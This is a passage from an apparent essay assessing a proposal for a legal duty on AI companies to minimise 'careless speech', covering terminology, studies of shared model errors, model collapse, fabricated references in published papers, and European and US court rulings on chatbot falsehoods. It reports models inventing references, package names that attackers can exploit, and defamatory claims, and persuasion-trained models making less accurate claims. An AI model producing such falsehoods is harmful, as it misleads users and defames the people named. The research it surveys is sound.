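The defence deals with the complaint about perception, but a better reason to doubt it is that "hallucination" doesn't yet have a settled technical meaning. "Mouse" works as a technical term because everyone agrees which object it refers to, whereas "hallucination" may mean a false statement, a statement missing from the source, or an answer that disappointed a customer.

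Pantsar and Fabry would prefer to replace mental metaphors with "inaccurate", "factually incorrect" or "wrong". The programmer Simon Willison argued in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, a post from April 2023, that warning the public mattered more than choosing the correct term, even if "lie" wrongly implies an intention. He may have been right about public warnings, but "lie" would be a bad word for a research paper, where readers need to know whether a model's answer conflicted with its own estimate of the truth.

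### Botshit, slop and workslop

Hannigan, McCarthy and Spicer used "botshit" in 2024 for chatbot content that people use uncritically. The word shifts attention from the model to what people do with its output. A reference to a non-existent article in a chatbot's reading list becomes botshit if a student copies it into her thesis, but not if a librarian catches it first. The word is therefore useful to employers and universities, which control how their members use assistants but not how companies build them.

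The distinction is easily lost. In an article about the proposal by Wachter and colleagues, the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin uses "botshit" to mean AI-generated falsehoods themselves. Used this way, the word adds little to "bullshit" except that a machine produced it.

"Slop" concerns quality and quantity. In May 2024, Willison published a post titled "Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content". By that description, a thousand accurate but pointless web pages are slop, while a wrong answer to a question somebody asked is not. "Workslop" is AI-generated office work, such as a report or a set of slides, that looks finished but has so little substance that a colleague must redo it, though every sentence in it may be true. Both words are closer to Wyatt's definition of bullshit, which requires an assertion to be useless, than to any word for error.

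### Which names have caught on

"Hallucination" is the prevailing term among AI companies and the firms that test their models. OpenAI used it in the GPT-4 report, in its 2025 research and for the rates it published with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Artificial Analysis uses it for a measure of guessing. Medical researchers also use the term, despite the psychiatrists' objections. The 2026 review of medical education sorts hallucinations into factual, context-conflicting, input-conflicting and citation types.

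NIST and some clinicians favor "confabulation", but even its advocates still use "hallucination". The semantic entropy paper has "hallucinations" in its title, although it calls the broad category unhelpful. De Boer and colleagues insist that errors in a language model's text are confabulations, then describe semantic entropy as a way to detect "likely hallucinations". The nuclear medicine report treats confabulations as one type of hallucination, whereas NIST treats the words as synonyms.

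Dictionaries have recognised both "hallucination" and "slop", which Merriam-Webster made its word of the year for 2025. The award is evidence of public attention, but not of agreement about what "slop" covers. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often people use all these terms, so their order after "hallucination" is uncertain. "Botshit" is probably one of the least used, although Routledge put it in the title of a journal paper.

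### The six answers

The table uses three definitions: the OpenAI paper's (plausible falsehoods), NIST's category, and the narrow sense, which requires an answer to be both wrong and arbitrary.

| Answer | Hallucination (Kalai and colleagues) | Confabulation (NIST) | Confabulation (narrow sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wrong birthplace | Yes | Yes | Only if the answer varies |
| B. "Reduces symptoms" | Only if the broader claim is false | Arguable, since it departs from the source | Only if false and variable |
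| C. One school's account of the war | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| D. Strong returns, no mention of risk | No | No | No |
| E. Article that does not exist | Yes | Yes | Only if the title varies |
| F. Correct year, guessed | No | No | No |

Whether a wrong birthplace is a confabulation in the narrow sense depends on the cause of the error. If the model names a different town each time it is asked, it is confabulating. If it names the same wrong town ten times, perhaps because its training text contained the mistake, it isn't, and the entropy of its answers is 0.

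By contrast, no definition in the table covers the guess about the bridge, but the method can still flag the question. A model that gives a different year on each attempt will have high entropy, even when one of the answers happens to be right.

"Hasty generalization" describes the drug summary more precisely than either medical term, because the assistant turned the result of one trial into a general claim. The term fits the other five cases much less well.

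NIST lists a separate risk, "information integrity", which includes content that may not distinguish fact from opinion or acknowledge uncertainty. The one-sided account of the war and the guessed year could both fall under this risk. So could the answer about the fund, because NIST's discussion of the risk extends to misleading content, though much of that discussion concerns deliberate disinformation. Of the critics' suggested terms, Emsley's "falsification" comes closest to describing what is wrong with the fund answer, since it includes omissions that distort the picture. It is also a charge of misconduct, so anyone using the term would have to decide whether to accuse the model, its developer or nobody.

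## Whether small untruths add up to a social harm

The names discussed so far describe what is wrong with an answer or with whatever produced it. Wachter and colleagues wanted a new name mainly because they expect such answers to harm society. Besides the immediate harm of being misinformed, they predict a collective harm that grows as people repeat careless speech, publish it and use it to train new models.

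Wachter and colleagues think it is too early for a full list of collective harms, but they expect accounts of history and science to become more uniform. Because models favour common text, majority accounts will reach far more readers than minority ones. Safety rules may add to this. An assistant that declines to discuss past violence against an ethnic group leaves that violence out of the history its users read. They compare this to *damnatio memoriae*, the ancient punishment of removing a disgraced person from coins, statues and public records.

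Wachter and colleagues also expect errors to feed back into the models. People already publish generated text as filler, for example to attract search engines, and developers collect text from the web to train the next model. They give Scots Wikipedia, the Scots-language edition, as an example of how a trusted source can go wrong. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote most of it by translating English word by word with a dictionary and keeping the English sentence structure, which made Scots look like English in a funny accent. Few people visited the pages, so the mistakes got little scrutiny. Developers treat Wikipedia as high-quality training text, and when Wachter and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots in January 2024, it wrote accented English.

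A person made the original errors, and ChatGPT may have picked up its bad Scots elsewhere on the web. But the case illustrates what an error needs to last: a trusted site, a prolific source and hardly any readers who know better.

### Volume and accumulation

Many errors can exist without accumulating. If a million people each ask about a different scholar and get a wrong birthplace, they form a million unrelated false beliefs, and most people will soon forget theirs. Errors accumulate if many people get the same one and repeat it, and nobody corrects it.

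The effect of correction is easy to calculate. Suppose people add *n* new errors to the public record each year and correct a share *c* of the existing ones. The total then settles at

$$S = \frac{n}{c}$$

If the record gains 1,000 errors a year and people correct half of all the errors in it each year, the total levels off at 2,000. If they correct only 2%, it levels off at 50,000, and if they correct none, it grows without limit. So a low error rate can do more damage than a high one if the errors are harder to notice and therefore corrected less often, which is why Wachter and colleagues worry about subtle mistakes.

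Sharing matters because people check claims by comparing sources. Suppose someone consults three sources on a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

or 2.8%. If all three writers took their answer from the same model, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. If they do that for half of all questions and work independently on the rest, the figure is 6.4%. Each source is as accurate as before, but comparing them offers less protection, and the reader can't tell, because three sources that agree look the same in either case.

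### Shared mistakes

People who use different models may still encounter the same untruths, because the models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another set of questions, most with ten options, pairs from a group of 349 models agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

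Models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People who miss a question probably tend to choose the same wrong options too. Without a human comparison, the study can't show that models share more errors than human experts do.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to the majority example in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law and took a majority vote. The models averaged about 75% correct. If their errors had been independent, a majority of 15 such models would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual vote was right 84.3% of the time, and the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

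Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, because the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. That is true for someone who already knows which model is best, but the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it was a reasonable choice for anyone else. A few of the shared failures came from flaws in the test. Some questions depended on a document that the prompt didn't include, and one answer option read "thirty percent (10%)". The models also had no web access, so the study measures shared errors of memory. Even so, the large gap between 84% and 98% supports this part of the argument about accumulation.

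Wachter and colleagues describe a case in which an otherwise harmless untruth becomes dangerous because models repeat it. Models sometimes invent the same non-existent software package repeatedly. An attacker can then predict the name, publish malicious code under it, and wait for programmers to install it.

### Uniform answers

The prediction about history covers both shared errors and correct answers that are all alike. If every assistant explained the First World War using the same school of historical thought, most readers would never learn that other schools exist.

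*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of uniformity, tested models on creative requests. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests, of the kind that people send to chatbots, 50 times each. A program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers was used to score how similar the responses were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of them compared it to a river.

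These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar the responses should be. Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired responses score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they acknowledge that this isn't a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline and found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also reliably got more varied responses by changing the prompt. Neither study measured how varied people's responses would be, and neither is about truth, since comparing time to a river isn't an error.

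Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) address knowledge more directly in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*. They asked leading models to write about a famous physicist. Over 100 attempts, the models named only about 6% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia list, most often Einstein. Asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, the models gave Euclid's proof every time, although mathematicians know at least 200 others. A test of accuracy would miss this narrowness because all the answers are correct. But many people asked to name a famous physicist would probably choose Einstein too.

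The most useful evidence comes from Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, because they compared models with web search and also looked for a trend. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, including historical events and public figures from 12 countries. They then split the responses into 70 million claims, grouped the claims that meant the same thing, and calculated

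$$D = e^H$$

where *H* is the same entropy that helps to detect guessing, here calculated from each group's share of the claims. If every group is equally common, *D* is the number of groups. If a few groups dominate, it is much lower.

GPT-5's claims were the most varied of any model's, with an average score of 2,621. The top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, about 19% more. Large models were less varied than small ones, and models were more varied when they received search results with the question than when they answered without them. For five of the eight countries that Wright and colleagues checked against Wikipedia, the models' claims reflected the English edition significantly more than the local-language edition.

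But variety had increased in most model families over the previous three years, whereas Wachter and colleagues expect it to decline over time. The measure doesn't account for whether claims are true, so a model that invented more claims could score higher. Few people read 40 web pages on a topic, so the comparison applies to what a large group of readers would see collectively. The study shows that models offer a narrower range of claims than the web does, at least on these topics, but not that the range is shrinking or that readers know of fewer accounts as a result.

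### Models trained on model output

Model output could still become more uniform if models increasingly learn from one another's text. When Wachter and colleagues wrote their paper, most of the evidence came from image models, and they thought language models would probably behave the same way. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, tested language models too. They trained a small model on human text, trained the next version on its output, and repeated this several times. The text got worse with each generation, and rare content disappeared first.

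Chance alone can cause this kind of loss. Suppose one in 1,000 documents contains a minority account of some event. A model learns this proportion perfectly and generates 1,000 new documents. Its successor trains only on those. The probability that none of them contains the minority account is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model in the chain can recover the account.

The remedy is to keep the original documents. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the human text in each round, the damage was much smaller. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) found that models avoided collapse if each round added generated text to the human text instead of replacing it. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that a range of different models also helps, but the evidence on shared errors suggests that many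 models may provide less diversity than one would expect.

Severe collapse therefore depends on a way of training that developers have good reason to avoid. Keeping old text is only a partial solution, because that text does not cover recent events and a language like Scots may have little good text to keep.

These experiments also support only part of the prediction. They show that rare content can disappear, and that would include rare errors. A wrong birthplace that appears on a single web page would probably be among the first things to go. An error can become more common from one generation of models to the next only if it is already common or models keep producing it. Nobody seems to have followed an ordinary factual error from one model's output through the web and into a later model, so it is plausible that errors spread this way, but it has not been shown.

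Errors can also return to models' answers without retraining. An assistant that searches the web can repeat a mistake that another assistant made and a user published yesterday. Wright and colleagues found that search results make answers more varied, but they warn that this benefit could disappear if generated text dominates the sources.

### Invented references in published papers

Scientific references are a good place to look for errors that enter a permanent record, because the existence of a cited paper can be checked. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint sites (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and the journal archive PubMed Central. They searched for each title in several databases and counted those they couldn't find. Some missing titles are ordinary mistakes or obscure works, so they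 treated only the excess over the pre-ChatGPT rate as invented.

By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, or about 12,700 invented references in that month. Assuming the trends continued until December, Zhao and colleagues estimate a total of 146,932 for 2025. They don't prove that language models produced the invented references, but the timing fits, and the excess was larger in fields where more authors seemed to write with AI.

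Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references untraceable rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half untraceable rose by 0.1 points.

Moderators and reviewers miss most invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in papers submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 preprints from bioRxiv to publication in journals, and 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

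An audit in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues found the same trend in biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers by February 2026. That corresponds to a very low *c* in the equation above, although many of the papers were recent and publishers may still correct some of them.

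The two studies disagree about the number of fabricated references. The *Lancet* audit by Topaz's team found just over 4,000 in about three years of papers, while Zhao and colleagues estimated twice that many in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. One reason is that the audit counted individual references that an AI system judged to be fabricated, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated a statistical excess. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article says the audit also excluded references without a working identifier, roughly 23% of the total, and suspects that many of the fakes are among those. The true number is very uncertain, but both studies found a steep rise.

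Neither study shows that invented references spread from paper to paper. Zhao and colleagues could hardly have detected this, because they accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. They would therefore have counted an invented article as real if several papers had copied the reference.

It is also unclear how many false beliefs these references cause. A claim can be true even if the source cited for it doesn't exist. Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but in one paper 18 of 30 seemed fabricated. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics, considers wholly invented references the "tip of the iceberg". He is more worried about inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations of real papers. That seems right, and these citations also make the harm harder to measure, because no database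 search will find them.

### What users learn

The evidence on users' knowledge is more encouraging. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 1,147 people, run for the UK AI Security Institute. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. They then researched two of these topics with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and rated the statements again.

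Doing research increased belief in true statements relative to false ones in both groups. The estimated effect was 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search users. In another study with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed, and found no significant change in what people learned.

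The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that chatbots left people in the trial "better informed, not worse". That fairly describes the average participant, but it is less certain that chatbots are as good as search. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance which differences would be too small to matter, and their interval for the difference extends beyond that range on both sides. The benefit of using a chatbot could have been about a third smaller or 50% larger than the benefit of using search.

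The trial also couldn't detect most small untruths, because it tested people only on statements the researchers chose. If a chatbot had given a participant the wrong date for a law, the error would have affected the results only if one of the statements was about that date. The sessions were short, the topics were widely discussed, and nobody tested participants months later. Still, anyone who predicts that chatbots will misinform the public has to explain why people knew more after using them.

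Chatbots may do more harm when they are trained to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a paper in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The study drew on 91,000 conversations with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025).

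The finding about accuracy doesn't contradict the trial, because it concerns the claims that the models made, whereas Luettgau and colleagues measured what people believed about a fixed set of statements. A persuasive chatbot could make many inaccurate claims without changing what people believed about those statements. The study in *Science* and the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues together suggest that the effect on users depends on what developers reward. The trial is good evidence about ordinary chatbots in 2024, but it doesn't cover a future product that a company has trained to persuade people.

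### What a long-term study would have to measure

Strong evidence shows that models share errors and that invented references enter published papers and stay there. The evidence that errors spread from those papers is much weaker, and almost nobody has studied whether they change what a population believes. Luettgau and colleagues write that data linking chatbot use to later attitudes and behaviour outside the laboratory "remain extremely sparse".

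To test whether small untruths accumulate, researchers would have to follow particular errors over several years. They could collect, say, 1,000 false claims that assistants make today, some shared by most assistants and others made by only one. They would also need a comparison group of equally plausible false claims that no assistant makes. Every six months, they would check which claims the newest models still repeat, how many new web pages contain or correct each claim, and how many people believe it. If Wachter and colleagues are right, the shared errors should spread to more web pages and gain more believers than the other claims.

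The researchers would also have to count the false beliefs that assistants correct. An assistant that gives someone one wrong date but corrects two myths she believed has improved her knowledge overall. To separate the effect of assistants from differences between the people who use them, a study could randomly assign some participants to answer their questions with an assistant and others to use ordinary sources. Ordinary sources are becoming difficult to find, since many search engines now put an AI-generated summary above their results.

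Uniformity should be measured separately from false beliefs, because a population could hold fewer false beliefs and still become less aware of minority views. Researchers could ask new history students each year to list the explanations they know for the First World War, and calculate *D* from their answers. A steady fall in *D* among heavy users of assistants, but not among other students, would be much better evidence for the prediction than any comparison of the models' text.

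## The proposal for a legal duty to tell the truth

A study like that would take years, and Wachter and colleagues want lawmakers to act on the risk now. In much of their paper, they look for European law that already requires AI companies to make their models truthful. They find very little, and end by proposing a new duty.

### Why existing law misses small untruths

Besides injury and defamation, existing laws cover speech that violates privacy, discriminates or endangers the public. Wachter and colleagues see no special difficulty in applying these laws to language models, because the harm is the same whether a person or a program wrote the words.

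But these rules require a victim, or at least a visible danger. A reader who takes one school of historians' explanation of the First World War for the whole story has lost no money and suffered no injury. She probably doesn't know anything went wrong, so she won't complain, and if she did, a court could hardly put a figure on her loss.

The gap is slightly smaller than this suggests, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data accurate, whether or not an error costs anyone money. In April 2024 the campaign group noyb relied on this rule in a complaint against OpenAI, because ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. The scholar whose birthplace was misstated could try a similar complaint. The other five sample answers aren't about a person, so the rule would hardly apply to them, unless the non-existent article carries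 a real author's name.

### Who would owe the duty

Wachter and colleagues assume that an AI system can't have legal duties, which leaves three groups of people and companies.

Users already have some. An advertiser must describe products accurately, and remains responsible for a false claim that an assistant wrote for her.

The duty could also apply to providers of specialised tools. A chatbot that sorts patients by urgency does part of a clinician's job, so it seems reasonable to give its maker some of a clinician's obligations. The law doesn't always do this. Companies that sell medical AI must show that it is safe and effective, but the maker of COMPAS, a program that judges use in sentencing, doesn't have to meet the judiciary's standards of transparency.

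The hardest case is the provider of a general model, such as OpenAI or Meta, whose product answers questions about almost anything. Wachter and colleagues suggest that if a model works across many fields that each have a duty of truthfulness, one might combine those duties into a general one. This is less convincing than the argument about specialised tools. Professional duties come with a role that someone has accepted, and a person who talks about medicine and law at dinner doesn't take on the duties of a doctor and a lawyer. A company that advertises its product as a research assistant can less easily claim that it hasn't accepted such a role.

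### The search through European law

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The European Convention on Human Rights binds states. Neither usually binds a private company directly, so even a clear duty of truthfulness in one of them would affect OpenAI only if a court or legislature extended it to companies.

Neither contains a general duty to tell the truth. Freedom of expression protects incorrect statements too, and truth matters mainly when speech conflicts with another right, such as privacy. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled that people have no right to be free of false content, and it does not see it as its role to settle historical facts.

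Wachter and colleagues find narrower duties for journalists, advertisers, researchers, schools and archives, and ask whether each could cover AI companies. European courts define journalism broadly enough to include a man's YouTube video of police officers. AI companies also publish research, but a researcher's duty of honesty might apply to OpenAI's scientists and not to ChatGPT. Among the duties connected with free expression, Wachter and colleagues consider those of libraries and archives the most promising, because people increasingly use models to retrieve knowledge.

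That comparison supports only part of what they want. A library's job is to keep a broad collection and accurate records, not to guarantee what the books say, so it hasn't failed if it lends out a mistaken history of the war. The analogy is a good argument for representing sources fairly, which would help with the one-sided account of the war and the drug summary, but not for requiring that every birthplace be right.

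Companies have an economic right to conduct business, but the EU may limit it in the public interest. For example, the EU's Court of Justice has accepted a rule against marketing wine as "easily digestible". A legal duty to tell the truth, which legislators haven't created, could therefore also be a lawful restriction.

The EU's AI Act doesn't fill the gap either. Companies must tell users that they are dealing with a chatbot, but that doesn't help users judge whether its answers are right. Providers of general models must document them, and those whose models took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". Wachter and colleagues doubted that careless speech would count as one. The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 lists four such risks for providers to assess (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control,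 cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), none of which covers an ordinary error such as a wrong date.

The Digital Services Act protects companies that neutrally host other people's content, as long as they act when they learn that some of it is illegal. It also requires the largest platforms and search engines to reduce the risks of disinformation. A company whose model writes the text is not a neutral host, so it probably can't claim the protection. Wachter and colleagues think it may also escape the duties. A large search engine that adds a model keeps its duties, but even those are a poor fit for careless speech, because they target falsehoods that could disrupt an election or endanger public health.

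### Liability for damage

When Wachter and colleagues wrote their paper, the EU was negotiating two directives on compensation. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove that a company was at fault, for example by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. The withdrawal made little difference for small untruths, since claimants would still have had to prove damage.

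The new Product Liability Directive did become law and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Damage means death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. If the retired teacher lost her savings in the fund, that loss would not count as damage.

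Product liability may not cover even physical injury when the cause is bad information. In the Krone case of 2021, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The Court of Justice ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product. The case was decided under the old directive, but the preamble to the new one also states that information is not a product. It remains open whether an assistant's answer is information or part of how the software works.

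### The autocomplete case

The precedent that Wachter and colleagues find most promising is the *Google "Autocomplete"* judgment (2013) of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH). The case concerns a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics, and its founder, R.S. In May 2010, R.S. noticed that when he typed his name into Google, it suggested adding "Scientology" or "Betrug" (fraud). He denied any connection with either, and said that no search result showed one. The courts in Cologne rejected his claim. In the appeal court's view, users could learn from the suggestions only that other people had searched for those words, which was true.

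The BGH disagreed. It reasoned that users expect, or at least think it possible, that a suggestion relates to the name they typed, so the pairing implied a real connection between R.S. and fraud. Google's own program had made the pairing, so Google couldn't rely on the protection for companies that pass on other people's content. WILMap's *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*, a summary in a Stanford database of such rulings, describes Google as "a creator of content" in this case.

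Even so, the BGH did not make Google liable for every harmful suggestion. Developing the software was a legitimate business, and Google's fault, if any, lay in taking too few precautions. Google did not have to check suggestions in advance. In principle it became liable only once it knew of a violation, and after someone reported one, it had to prevent similar violations in future. The BGH sent the case back to Cologne for a new decision, so Wachter and colleagues go too far when they describe it as a case in which Google was held liable for defamation.

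They also slightly overstate what users expect. In their account, users expect autocomplete to reflect the truth about whatever they are searching for, but the BGH required only an expectation of some connection, which is much weaker. Still, as with autocomplete, a company can't escape responsibility for a language model's output by explaining that it is only statistics, if ordinary readers will take it as a statement about the world.

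Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the case involved damage to a reputation and that the judgment creates no duty to guarantee accuracy in advance. These limits are more serious than they admit. A notice system needs someone who recognises the error and has a reason to report it. R.S. met both conditions, but nobody has a similar personal reason to report an error about the causes of the First World War. In the earlier equation *S* = *n*/*c*, notice increases the rate of correction *c* but does not reduce the number of new errors *n*. Notice could work well for a mistake that many people receive, because one complaint might fix it for everybody, but the subtle errors that worry Wachter and colleagues would attract the fewest complaints.

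The BGH also weighed R.S.'s rights against Google's freedom to do business, and the balance favoured R.S. because the suggestions were untrue. Without an injured person, the court would have had only a general public interest to weigh against Google's freedom. Legislatures usually make that kind of judgement, so the case only weakly supports a duty that protects no one in particular.

### Rulings on AI answers

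A German court has since gone further. In January 2026, according to two related publishers, a Google search for one of their names with the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, a generated summary, that began by confirming that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. They complained to Google on 2 February but found a similar text on 10 February. On 28 May, the Munich regional court banned most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026).

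The ruling treats an AI Overview as Google's own content and holds Google directly liable for it, without the protection given to hosts and search engines. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but the theory of liability unusual. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons: the Overview used its own words, it made claims that were in none of its sources, and people it defamed would have no remedy if the law treated it like a list of search results. Google had argued that users could check the links. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the company repeated this argument after the court rejected it.

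Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* describes a similar order from Aachen in September 2026. When people searched for why a local doctor had left his post, Google's AI Mode answered with a serious criminal allegation. The court proceedings it described were real but involved another former professor. The court issued the order before hearing from Google, which can still challenge it.

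A Berlin court had taken a different view in June. It treated AI Overviews as a new format for search results and found that one had not infringed a perfume company's trademarks. An important difference is that the Berlin summary accurately repeated its sources. Google announced an appeal in the Munich case but then settled, so no higher court has resolved the disagreement.

American companies may have a defence in Section 230, a law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide. No US court has squarely decided whether the law covers text that a model writes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) argues that it probably doesn't, because a company whose program invents an accusation has helped to create the accusation.

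OpenAI won the best-known American case, though such protection wasn't decisive. *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (報新聞, 2026), a Taiwanese survey of these disputes, recounts that a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. ChatGPT wrongly replied that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights group. In May 2025 a Georgia court found that the journalist hadn't believed the claim and that a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken it as fact. Walters also failed to prove negligence or harm. The two courts thus disagreed about how much a reader's ability to doubt an answer should protect the company, though a single reader who disbelieved the claim is an easier case than the general public.

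Other American suits are unresolved. In July 2026, Google lost its bid to end the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false claims about him, including one of sexual assault. Starbuck had settled with Meta in 2025. A public figure in the US has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which is difficult when a program wrote the statement. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) calls Starbuck's theory of how to prove actual malice "sensational".

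Chatbot errors can lead to legal claims other than defamation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Canada, 2024), an airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) reports that the tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The error was small, but the customer had relied on it and could show what it cost him. The Greek newspaper Proto Thema reports a more serious claim from November 2026, which no court has yet tested. A Danish man alleges that ChatGPT told him he could withhold rent without risking eviction, and that he lost his home.

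The six sample answers would fare roughly as follows under existing law:

| Answer | Most likely claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A. Wrong birthplace | Correction under data protection law | Only the scholar has a reason to bring it |
| B. "Reduces symptoms" | Compensation for an injured patient | Proving that the wording caused the injury |
| C. One school's account of the war | None | No identifiable loss |
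| D. Strong returns, no mention of risk | Negligent misstatement | The reader must have relied on it and lost money |
| E. Article that does not exist | Usually none | The loss is a few wasted minutes |
| F. Correct year, guessed | None | The answer is true |

### The duty that Wachter and colleagues propose

Wachter and colleagues propose that providers of both general models and specialised tools should have a legal duty to minimise careless speech. The duty is only to minimise it because they believe that models of this type will always produce some. Providers would have to align their models with ground truth and draw on varied and representative sources, so that a model doesn't repeat a claim just because it is the most common one in the training text.

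The remaining provisions concern who controls this process. Companies would report to public institutions and civil society on how they align their models. On especially contentious topics, they would consult local stakeholders so that the models' answers reflect a range of views. The public would also help decide on fine-tuning, retraining and guardrails. Wachter and colleagues see OpenAI's "Democratic inputs to AI" grants, which paid teams to develop ways for stakeholders to shape models, as a step in the right direction. But they don't want AI companies alone to oversee such work, because private firms would then control what counts as true.

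The proposal outlines a law but does not specify a regulator, a penalty, an acceptable level of error or whether a misinformed reader could sue.

They also compare careless speech, in passing, to environmental harm, which is likewise gradual and hard to trace to one victim. This comparison supports their proposal better than the autocomplete case does. Regulators can limit what a factory emits without waiting for a particular neighbour to fall ill. Similarly, a regulator could require companies to publish audited rates of wrong answers and misleading summaries, and to reduce them. But emission limits normally rest on evidence that the pollutant does harm, and the evidence that small untruths accumulate is still incomplete. The existing evidence may be enough to justify compulsory measurement, which is fairly cheap and would improve that evidence, but it is a weaker case for heavy fines.

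### Negligent falsehood

An earlier paper, *Truthful AI* (2021) by Owain Evans and colleagues, proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a contemporary AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. They preferred this standard to a ban on lying because it is hard to establish whether a machine intends to deceive. Institutions would assess systems before and after release.

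This standard is closer to ordinary negligence than careless speech is. Suppose an assistant gives the wrong birthplace for someone because every reliable source has the same mistake. The answer is careless speech but not a negligent falsehood, since no available check would have revealed the error. If the assistant had a correct source open and misread it, the answer is probably both. The standard would also become stricter as systems improved, even if its wording stayed the same.

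Read literally, the definition of a negligent falsehood also covers the guess about the bridge, if the model had only a 40% chance of being right and could have recognised this. It doesn't cover the fund example, where every statement is true, and probably doesn't cover the account of the war. A regulator could measure negligent falsehoods more easily than careless speech, but would leave out much of what Wachter and colleagues wanted to capture. "Unacceptably likely" also needs a number, which should surely be different for a drug dose than for a pub quiz.

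### Objections and replies

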